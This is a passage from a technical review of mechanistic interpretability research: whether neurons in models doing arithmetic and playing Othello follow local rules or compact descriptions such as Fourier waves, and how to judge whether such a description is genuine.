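Such rules are common. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same matching procedure to neurons that Llama-3-8B uses in all three of symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. By direct count, about 79% of the labels for symbolic addition describe the result rather than the numbers being added.

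Naganna and colleagues also studied problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Because the copied activity came from a run that had already reached the right answer, the experiment shows that these neurons carry the answer, but not whether they carry it as rules, digits or waves.

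The neurons' roles were more consistent across formats than their labels. Only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons matched the same families of rules in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Naganna and colleagues give more weight to a looser measure, on which the labels for any two formats overlapped by 75% on average. The labels may differ because many neurons work somewhat differently in different formats, or because the labels are rough summaries that change when a neuron's score crosses the 60% threshold.

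*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about the missing step. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model seems to add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February, even though it represents months as points on a circle and might have answered by moving six places around it.

To find where the model does the addition, Feucht and colleagues searched each layer for a few directions that carry the starting month, the number of months to add or the answer. Copying activity along these directions just before the MLP in layer 18 changed the starting month or the number to add with over 95% success. Just after the MLP, the starting month was much harder to change and the answer had appeared. The same happened with weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

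Copying activity from "6+8=" into an unrelated month question tended to make the model answer February, and copying activity from the August question into a sum tended to make it answer 14. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activity produced the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

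Feucht and colleagues then found directions in which the activity follows waves of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They found these directions using only ordinary sums, but could use them to change the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. This is better evidence than a good fit, because the waves predicted results on tasks that weren't used to find them. However, they had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, which they think suggests that the waves alone may not fully override the later computation.

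They identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of that layer, that take part in the addition for all these tasks. The neurons fall into separate groups. Each group computes the sum for one period, and its neurons write their output to the circle for that period. Nanda and colleagues found a similar division by frequency in their small network. In both cases, the analysts could keep neurons as their units of analysis and still describe them with waves.

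These results suggest a way to reconcile the two claims, in which a small group of neurons in layer 18 forms the sum as waves and many neurons in later layers convert it into a particular number token. The later neurons would look like rules about the result because each promotes a limited set of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe two stages in the same order in GPT-J. But nobody has yet shown that the thousands of rule-like neurons in Llama follow from the waves in layer 18, and the rules with unusual divisors are a reason to doubt that all of them do.

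The combination may not hold for other models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, how the model splits numbers into tokens determines whether Fourier structure appears. If an answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, which leads to circular representations. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and which representation emerges depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. All the pretrained models in the studies above also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current frontier models.

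### Experiments that would separate the readings

The existing ablations don't show whether the neurons follow rules or waves. Removing neurons that respond to results ending in 8 should hurt performance on problems with such results in either case, because a neuron that follows a wave of period 10 also contributes most at particular last digits. Distinguishing the two explanations requires testing cases where they predict different effects.

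The numbers 151, 159 and 161 are one such case for the tens digit. On the circle of period 100, 159 and 161 are only 7.2 degrees apart, while 151 and 159 are 28.8 degrees apart. If the neurons for the tens place follow a slow wave, their activity should be more similar for 159 and 161 than for 151 and 159. If they represent the digit itself, the reverse should hold, because 151 and 159 both have a 5 in the tens place. Baeumel and colleagues found that these neurons behave similarly on problems with the same pair of tens digits, which both accounts predict.

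Researchers could also move the activity to a point between two digits. One step on the circle of period 10 is 36 degrees, so turning 18 degrees from 8, with matching half-steps on the other short-period circles, lands halfway between 8 and 9. If the later layers use the waves directly, the model should split most of its probability between answers ending in 8 and 9, and likewise for every other pair of neighbouring digits. A lookup table has no entry halfway between two digits, so there would be no reason to expect such a regular pattern from one. Feucht and colleagues have already moved the waves, but only to whole-number targets.

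A range rule can be tested on results outside its range. A neuron that detects results between 150 and 180 should not respond to results from 250 to 280 or 350 to 380, but one that follows a wave of period 100 should. There are already some signs of repetition every 100. One Llama3-8B neuron, which Nikankin and colleagues assigned to results with a 6 in the tens place, gives some of its strongest support to 63, 163, 263, 363, 663 and 963. Feucht and colleagues found that copying a sum of 14 from a month question also made 114 more likely. These cases count against simple ranges, but digit rules would explain them as well as waves do.

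The claim that the rules are unrelated needs to be tested across neurons. In the small networks, a neuron's input phase predicts its output phase, so researchers can work out how the rest of a layer behaves from part of it. They could look for a similar formula in half of a language model's arithmetic neurons, then use it to predict the other half's output weights from their input weights. These predictions should be accurate if one short formula generates the rules, but no better than guesses based on how common each type of rule is if the rules are unrelated.

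## Othello networks and how often a compact description has been found

Networks trained on the board game Othello contrast with the arithmetic cases. Researchers found a much simpler way to describe what such a network represents, but the computation that produces that representation still looks like a large collection of local rules.

### How the network represents the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict each move from the list of earlier moves alone. On new games, its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the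 time. Removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data raised this only to 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised whole games.

Legal moves depend on the position of the discs, so Li and colleagues trained probes, classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums, got at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% when applied to an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

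*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might work out the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Li and colleagues partly answered this by adjusting the network's activity until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained network, but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") rather than as black or white. The accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6%.

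The labels matter so much because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. Even if the network stores m and t along separate directions, no weighted sum of the two gives their product, but a probe with a hidden layer can multiply them. The 75% fits this explanation, because about 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76%.

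Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also edited the network's representation of the board by adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activity. After they flipped a disc this way, the network's predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier nonlinear method and 2.7 with no edit. Some attention heads also attended only to every second move, and so to one player's moves, which suggests that the network itself tracks "mine" and "yours".

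Later work supports the finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board without supervision at up to 99% accuracy. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, found that linear "mine" and "yours" probes also work for games with altered rules.

Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on two versions of Othello that differ only in the names of the squares. The probe directions for the two versions seemed unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Rotating one set onto the other raised the similarity to 0.98. Random directions reach 0.68 after the same procedure, so the 0.98 alone is weaker evidence than it looks. But they also fitted a single rotation to the network's activity and applied it to new games. At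 every layer except the last, the rotated activity led to almost perfect predictions under the other set of names. In this case, the apparent difference between the two representations came from the choice of axes.

The board may have an even shorter description. With a separate direction for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares, there are 192 directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) instead treats squares and colours as separate concepts. If a single rule combined a vector for the square with a vector for its state, that rule and 67 vectors (64 for the squares and 3 for the states) would replace the 192 directions.

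### How the network works out the board and the legal moves

An accurate probe shows that the network represents the board, but not how it computes the board from the moves or uses the board to predict the legal moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* examines both steps.

For the first step, its main example is a neuron in the second layer that fires when the opponent has just played A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a disc at A4 may well have trapped others along that line. But the neuron's firing doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, so it sometimes makes mistakes that later layers have to correct. The rule also doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

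The working note behind this example, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, suggests, as a hypothesis to verify later, that many similar rules combine to produce the network's estimate of the board. It adds that the estimate for a square often moves up and down between layers, as it would if fallible rules were overriding one another. This is fairly weak evidence for a claim about the entire first step.

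The evidence on legal moves is much stronger. A move is legal if at least one line of discs has the right pattern. The post reports 1,036 such patterns and 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for one move with an F1 score above 0.99. A score of 1 means a neuron fires on every board with one of its patterns and on no other board. The neurons above 0.99 in the fifth to seventh layers cover 75.2% of the patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raises this to 90.6%.

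These coverage percentages are probably too low. By direct count, 76 of the 1,036 patterns belong to the four centre squares, which are occupied from the start, so nobody can move there. The neurons cover about 81% of the remaining 960 patterns at the strict threshold and about 98% at the looser one.

All the patterns follow from one instruction: start at an empty square, go in any of the eight directions, pass over one or more opposing discs and end on one of your own. The same instruction works for boards of other sizes. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that such a list may therefore be a crisp algorithm. This argument applies to the patterns but not necessarily to the neurons, because the Othello studies give no formula for predicting which patterns share a neuron or how strongly each neuron acts. In modular addition, frequency and phase play that role.

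Singh and colleagues measured how many neurons follow rules. In one layer, decision trees with up to four questions in a row explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They suggest that the rest take part in more distributed computation, but the limit of four questions may explain why some of those neurons fell short. A line with three opposing discs needs five conditions: one for the empty square, three for the opposing discs and one for the player's own disc at the end. By direct count, 428 of the 960 usable patterns need five or more conditions.

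Their ablations show that the rules matter but are incomplete. For each square, they switched off the neurons matched to one pattern that makes a move there legal. They then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. The effect is specific to the pattern, but even in the first group the move usually kept at least 1% of its original probability.

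Maar tested the first step more directly in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) and got a negative result. Maar matched neurons to exact rules for flipping discs that each specify a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the end of the line. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the others with their averages. This predicted the network's flips no better than replacing every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons remained. Maar calls this mild evidence against rule-following neurons and says the code may have a bug. The A4 neuron doesn't exactly fit these rules because it ignores who owns the discs, so the network may use rougher rules than the ones Maar tested.

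Maar had more success with attention. A single rule approximates it across the whole board by copying each disc's colour from earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. The rule agreed with the real attention layers on about 82% of occupied squares, so part of the first step has a short but rough description.

The division into two steps is only approximate. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. They suspect that the network also has shortcuts for late positions, where few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves.

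The network's architecture may explain much of this untidiness. Working out the board exactly by replaying the game takes up to 60 updates in sequence, but the network has only eight layers and can't feed a finished board back into its early layers. Commenters on the post argued that combining many partial clues may be close to the best such a network can do. If so, Othello-GPT provides little evidence about whether training would prefer local rules when a neater procedure was available. One commenter suggested training a narrower network on fewer but more varied games to see whether it groks.

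### The cases so far

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the paths of planets in new solar systems well. They then fine-tuned it to output gravitational forces and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The formula was not Newton's law, and it differed between slices of the data. They concluded that the model had learned "piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model".

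A model that doesn't use Newton's law may still have a compact description. The simulation left out the forces between planets, so each planet follows an ellipse. A model could in principle predict a planet's path from the shape of its ellipse without computing any force.

| Task | What the neurons look like | Compact description | How well researchers have verified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Hundreds respond to scattered sets of numbers | A few waves, with neurons acting as samples of an integral | Fits, ablations and loose error bounds, all in small networks |
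| Modular multiplication | None follows an ordinary wave | Waves in the discrete logarithm | Fits only |
| Permutation groups | Disputed: matrix multiplication or coset detection | Group representations | Fits and ablations of the logits |
| Addition in language models | Thousands match simple rules about numbers | Partial: waves with a few periods and a straight line | Fits and interventions, with the adding step only partly traced |
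| Othello, representing the board | Mostly studied through directions, not single neurons | One direction for each state of each square | Probes and interventions, with replications |
| Othello, computing the board and moves | Hundreds detect local patterns | Partial: one instruction generates the legal-move patterns | Ablations with specific but incomplete effects |
| Planetary orbits | Not examined | None found | Tests of behaviour after fine-tuning |

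### Why the table is not a base rate

Most rows contain at least a partial compact description, but this doesn't mean that most networks have one. Researchers chose several of these tasks because they already understood the mathematics. Trigonometric identities, discrete logarithms and group representations were in textbooks before anyone looked for them in a network. No comparable theory exists for most of what a language model does, such as choosing the next word of a news story.

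Publication bias makes the sample even less representative. A researcher who tries ten changes of basis and finds nothing has little to publish, and readers rarely learn how many attempts came before a success. Maar's failed experiment is public because a student wrote up a bachelor's thesis project on a forum.

A row in the table can also change even if the network doesn't, as happened with the Othello board and modular multiplication once researchers tried different labels. An empty cell may therefore mean only that nobody has yet thought of the right way to describe the network.

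Automated searches don't necessarily solve this problem. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which, according to its title, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. Linear probes trained with the right labels can recover nearly the whole board state, so a simple description existed and the autoencoders missed most of it.

Studying one neuron at a time creates the opposite bias, towards finding heuristics, because simple rules are easier to recognise than complicated structures. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 forum post, acknowledges this even though it argues that heuristics are the main thing networks learn.

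### The heuristics hypothesis and its critics

The post defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data. It proposes that networks generalise by combining heuristics in new ways, and that larger models improve mostly by learning and combining more of them. Its author guesses that explaining one pass through a network might take between a thousand and a million heuristics, and cites the Othello rules and the arithmetic rules of Nikankin and colleagues as evidence. The author accepts that a model might eventually learn a general algorithm for arithmetic, but expects very capable systems to arrive before then.

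Since a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce any computation, the author relies on the narrower prediction that people will be able to understand the heuristics. A critic replied that this doesn't follow from the hypothesis, because logic gates are easy to understand individually, but a computer built from them is almost impossible to understand at that level. Another critic proposed limits that would make the hypothesis testable, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five earlier ones, or that its inputs and outputs carry at most 30 bits. The author preferred to gather more evidence before committing to such limits.

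The most concrete disagreement was about ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4, a model from 2023, is especially good at decoding shifts of 13, which are by far the most common, as one would expect if it had memorised them. But it also decodes shifts of one much better than their rarity would suggest. A critic took this as a sign that the model uses a general procedure that makes more errors as the number of steps grows.

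The author replied that the model could have a heuristic for moving a letter one place and a limited ability to repeat it. He or she granted that the critic might call this an algorithm. Both "heuristic" and "algorithm" would fit, because the single instruction "take the next letter" generates all 26 rules from "a becomes b" to "z becomes a".

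## Why being compact in some basis is not enough

Every function can be written as a single term in some basis, because a basis can include the function itself. Suppose a network has memorised a random answer for each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. An analyst could make this table of answers the first element of a new basis and report that the network uses only one basis function. But describing that function would require writing out the whole table, which takes about 87,000 bits. Since every network is compact in some basis, finding such a basis can't show that a heuristic ensemble was an artifact.

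Any weight matrix can be made compact even if only rotations are allowed. The singular value decomposition rotates the inputs and the neurons separately to make the matrix diagonal. For 512 neurons with 113 input weights each, this replaces 57,856 weights with 113 numbers, and it works even if the weights are random. But specifying the two rotations takes another 57,743 numbers, so the total is still 57,856.

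This is why description length has to include the basis:

total length = length of the basis + length of the network's description in that basis

The Fourier basis does well on this measure because one line of text generates all 113 of its functions.

### The choice of language

Kolmogorov complexity generalises this comparison by allowing any computer program as a description. Let U be a universal programming language, meaning one that can express any computation. The complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program q that outputs it:

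K_U(x) = min { length(q) : U(q) = x }

The result depends on the language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This holds because we can turn the shortest program for x in V into a program in U by putting an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of it. So K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

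This constant can be larger than the difference in dispute. An interpreter may take thousands of bits, while choosing five of the 56 frequencies takes about 22. Someone could design a universal language with a very short command that prints the weights of one particular network. The theorem would still hold, but the constant would have to include the bits needed to describe those weights.

The theorem is more useful for a family of objects than for a single object. A full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits for p = 113 and about 10 million for p = 1,009, whereas a formula grows only by the few extra bits needed to write p. As p increases, the difference in length between the table and the formula eventually exceeds any constant. Finding the same formula in networks with many moduli is therefore better evidence than finding it in one network.

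What the program has to output also matters. If it only has to reproduce the answers, "(a+b) mod p" is enough, however the network works inside. If it has to output the weights, it can repeat the training. When training is deterministic, the training code, the settings and the random seed fix every weight, and for a small arithmetic network they might fill a few pages. The same goes for Othello-GPT, because a program can regenerate its random training games. Neither program explains how the network gets its answers. A useful description has to specify what the network's parts compute and how they combine, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't require that.

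### What a failed search shows

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first object with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would then describe the object in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Any program that prints an object gives an upper bound on its complexity, but in general we can't prove that no shorter one exists.

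A short, faithful description of a network refutes the claim that the network can only be described by a list of rules, but failing to find such a description doesn't prove the claim. In modular multiplication, for example, Nguyen's relabelling revealed waves that didn't show up in the ordinary Fourier basis. A short description also refutes the claim only for the part of the network it covers. If a formula reproduces 433 neurons and leaves out 79, those 79 might still need a list.

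A counting argument shows that most objects have no short description. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in 1,000 strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten bits. But training doesn't pick networks at random from all possible networks, so we can infer little from this about any particular trained network.

A failed search is still some evidence that no short description exists, if the search would probably have found one. An analyst can also prove a narrower claim, for example by checking every rule in a fixed vocabulary and showing that none of them fits a given neuron.

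### Renaming the numbers

The Fourier description depends on the order of the numbers, and a network with one-hot inputs never receives that order directly. Suppose someone renames the numbers modulo 7 and uses the new names for both inputs and answers:

| New name | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old number | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| cos(2π·old/7) | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

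Renaming the numbers so that 1 + 2 = 3 reads "2 plus 3 is 1" doesn't change which networks training produces, apart from the names, or how likely each one is. If we move each starting weight to the position of the new name, every neuron computes the same sum as before. The loss and gradients are the same too, so the two networks stay identical, apart from the names, at every step. Since the starting weights are independent random draws, the rearranged starting point is exactly as likely as the original.

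The Fourier transform, however, changes a lot. The bottom row of the table is a single wave of frequency 1 in the old order, but in the new order about 3% of its variance is at frequency 1, 29% at frequency 2 and 69% at frequency 3. With p = 113 and a random renaming, each of the 56 frequencies gets 1.8% of the variance on average, and the largest typically gets about 8%. An analyst who didn't know about the renaming would see hundreds of irregular neurons, even though the network runs the same algorithm.

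To see the waves, the analyst has to know the hidden cyclic order. Specifying an order of 113 numbers takes about 600 bits, if we ignore harmless renamings that only turn one frequency into another, such as doubling every number. At 8 bits per weight, listing one neuron's input weights takes 904 bits. Describing them as a wave takes about 22 bits for the frequency, phase and magnitude, or about 622 including the order. If 512 neurons share the order and each follows a single wave, their input weights take about 12,000 bits, including the order, instead of 463,000.

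The analyst may not even need the 600 bits, because they can work out the order from the table of correct answers. In the example, repeatedly adding the number named 2 gives 0, 2, 3, 1, 5, 6, 4, which is the old order. Repeatedly adding any other number except 0 would also work and would only change which frequency is which. The task therefore determines the order, and the analyst can find it without looking at the network's weights. No such table exists for most of what a language model does.

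### Whether the Fourier basis is natural

Researchers have debated online how surprising the modular-addition algorithm is. One participant argued that a one-hot input represents a number as a position and not as a size, which makes addition a convolution. If 1ₐ is the function that equals 1 at a and 0 elsewhere, then

(1ₐ ∗ 1_b)(t) = Σₛ 1ₐ(t−s) · 1_b(s) = 1₍ₐ₊b₎(t)

where the positions wrap around. The Fourier transform is essentially the only change of basis that simplifies all convolutions at once, so on this view a network built from matrix multiplications has an obvious reason to use it.

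Another participant objected that the same argument would imply Fourier waves for ordinary addition of one-hot numbers, where they expected a trained network to turn each number into a size and add the sizes. The first participant had trouble seeing how the two tasks differ, since ordinary addition is the same as modular addition with a modulus too large for any sum to reach. A third thought the explanation would have been more impressive if it had come before the algorithm was found instead of nine and a half months later. The first replied that another researcher had roughly predicted it.

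The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark later found in language models gives some support to both sides, because it combines a straight line with circles.

The strongest case for the Fourier basis starts from what addition does. Adding b shifts every number b places around the cycle. With w again short for 2πk/p, this shift moves the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) to (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))), which is a rotation by the angle wb. For p = 113, every shift rotates the same 56 planes, one for each frequency, and leaves the constant function unchanged. A shift by one place rotates each plane by a different angle, so no other plane maps onto itself under that shift. The task therefore determines the planes, and the analyst can choose only the axes within each plane, which sets where the phase starts.

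A shift is also simple in the indicator basis, since it just moves each indicator along. But when both numbers vary, the convolution takes 12,769 products in the indicator basis, one for each pair of positions, compared with 225 in the Fourier basis. The Fourier basis needs fewer because only waves of the same frequency combine, which gives four products for each of the 56 frequencies and one for the constant.

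Theory also gives a reason for training to favour these waves. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add k numbers modulo a prime p. A network's margin is the guaranteed gap between the right answer and the best wrong one, for a given overall size of the weights. They proved that if the network has at least 2^(2k−2)·(p−1) neurons, which is 448 for two numbers modulo 113, every neuron in the largest-margin network uses a single frequency and every frequency appears. Their trained network for four numbers modulo 47 matched this closely.

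The proof replaces ReLU with a power function. It describes the best possible network under one measure of weight size, and training may not reach that network. It also doesn't explain why transformers use only a few frequencies. But it derives the waves from the task and the training objective, without fitting them to a trained network.

### Maps that make any algorithm fit

A change of basis can be nonlinear, and nonlinear changes show that a good fit can mean little. Many researchers use *causal abstraction* to test whether a network runs a particular algorithm, by comparing how the two respond to interventions. Suppose a network sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. One algorithm for this task checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. To test whether the network runs this algorithm, an analyst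 looks for an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activity into new coordinates. One group of these coordinates should hold the result for the first pair. The analyst copies that group's values from one run into another and checks whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same change. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these checks that the network passes.

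Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task passes this test perfectly on any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible answer.
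- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because each input produces a distinct pattern of activity. The map can in effect look up which input produced the pattern and write the algorithm's intermediate result into one coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map turns the new combination of coordinate values into a pattern that makes the network give the required answer, so the analyst credits the network with computation that the map performs.

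The experiments suggest that training can find such maps in practice. On the matching task, flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". An algorithm based on the order of the names fitted randomly initialised models perfectly when the maps were flexible, although these models can't do the task. With linear maps, accuracy followed the models' ability at the task much more closely and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters.

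The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. The flexible map did badly when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences. But the maps for random networks did work on new examples of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test would not have ruled them out.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the theorem to an older philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on loose definitions, it is trivial to say that a physical system runs a particular program. They see the theorem as a stronger version of this argument, but they don't reject causal abstraction because of it. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much. In their view, a good explanation also has to predict what the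 system will do in new situations. For example, if a child passes the matching task with shapes and faces by using the general algorithm, the child should also pass it with arrows.

This reply is reasonable, but it implies that the test is incomplete. Geiger and colleagues expect predictions to fail when a map relies on quantities that play no part in how the system works. They also suggest that the right limits on maps may differ between systems and tasks, so the analyst has to justify the limits in each case.

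Limiting the map to linear functions doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network's activity, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that shifts the output in a certain way. The property then appears to control the output, even if the network never uses the property to determine the output.

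Addition in Llama-3.1-8B provides an example. The sum 27 + 64 carries a 1 into the tens place and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the carry value from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find a reliable carry, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a direction that could control the answer. Removing the two dimensions found by this map only lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% when random dimensions were removed. This is strong evidence that the model barely relies on them, but not proof, because language models sometimes compensate for missing parts. The same separating direction could also change the model's answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do.

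### Many explanations for one network

Even without flexible maps, the usual tests can accept many different explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list the candidate explanations.

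They first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give every correct answer when the rest is removed. They then assigned logic gates such as AND and OR to the neurons in each circuit and found an average of 536 consistent assignments per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that matched them. Both algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly, with 159 different matches in total.

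As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

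These XOR networks are an extreme case because XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has to get very little right. Modular addition with p = 113 has 12,769 input pairs. Many of the XOR explanations also differ only in where they place the same algorithm. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not apply to large models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports findings that suggest the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

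*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises the assumption that every network has one true decomposition, independent of what an analyst wants to explain. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. A compact description can refute the claim that none exists without being the only valid one, but not if the analyst's method would have found one like it in any network.

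### Conditions for an admissible basis

These failures suggest that a basis should meet five requirements before an analyst uses it to call a heuristic ensemble an artifact. The basis should have a short description, and the analyst should fix it before fitting, use the same one across neurons and layers, test it causally, and show that it does better than shuffled controls.

Counting the basis's description as part of the explanation's length rules out the custom function for a random table and the rotations that make any weight matrix diagonal. Unfamiliar bases can still qualify. The discrete logarithm takes one line to define, and even an arbitrary order of 113 numbers is worth specifying if it simplifies the description of hundreds of neurons.

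Fixing the basis in advance matters because a long enough search will find something that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that when the data allow several explanations, the chance of a spurious one increases with the size and complexity of the set of candidates. Scores from ablation tests are also highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of the method, a finding that *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) attributes to Miller and colleagues. Analysts can still discover a basis by exploring a network, as long as they then test it on other networks or on neurons they haven't examined.

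If neurons didn't have to share a basis, an analyst could give each one its own order of the numbers. If the analyst arranges 113 random weights from a normal distribution so that their ranking matches that of a cosine, the cosine explains about 90% of their variance by direct calculation. This is above the 85% threshold that Nanda and colleagues used for their neurons. Specifying each order takes about 600 bits, so the analyst has mostly moved the information from the weights into the basis. A single order can't do this for hundreds of random neurons at once. Requiring layers to share the order makes the test harder still, because the order that simplifies a neuron's input weights must also simplify its output weights.

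Causal tests need to show both that the described part is enough to produce the behaviour and that the network needs it. The carry in Llama passed a test of whether it could control the behaviour but failed a test of whether the network needed it. Even if a basis passes both tests, we may still not know which algorithm the network uses, just as good Fourier fits could not distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm.

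Shuffled controls measure how much of a search's success comes from the method itself. The analyst repeats the whole search, including any choice of basis, after shuffling the labels or replacing the trained network with a random one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* found that flexible maps worked just as well on untrained models, so their success couldn't be credited to training.

For modular addition, the Fourier basis meets all these conditions. It can be stated in one line, and the shifts determine its planes without reference to the weights. The same order works for the embedding, the neurons and the output weights. Ablations show that the key frequencies are necessary and sufficient. If the numbers were put in a random order, the strongest frequency would account for about 8% of a neuron's weight variance, far less than researchers found in trained networks.

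The helix in language models is a less clear case. It passed causal tests and a shuffled control, but Kantamneni and Tegmark chose its periods partly by looking at the model's activity. From base ten alone, one would expect periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2 for the last digit, but their formula includes only three of these. Feucht and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing their waves on tasks they hadn't used to find the waves.

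## Tests that do not depend on the analyst's basis

An analyst who follows all the requirements for an admissible basis still has to think of one, and may never try the right one if it is as unfamiliar as the discrete logarithm. Several groups have therefore developed tests that give the same result in many bases or compute a basis from the network itself.

### What "basis-independent" can mean

A result is basis-independent in the weakest sense if reordering the neurons or rescaling them by positive factors doesn't change it. A count of neurons that match a rule can meet this standard, because rescaling a neuron doesn't change which inputs activate it most. Rotating the layer's activity would change the count.

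A stricter standard requires the result to stay the same under any invertible linear map of a layer's activity, including maps that rotate, stretch or shear it. If the map is applied after the ReLU and the next layer's weights are adjusted to undo it, the network's outputs don't change. The rank of those weights also stays the same, but the number of weights close to zero can change.

A test can also use only the network's inputs and outputs. Rewriting the network's internals then can't change the result, as long as the outputs stay the same. But such a test can't distinguish two networks with identical outputs, even if one looks up its answers and the other calculates them.

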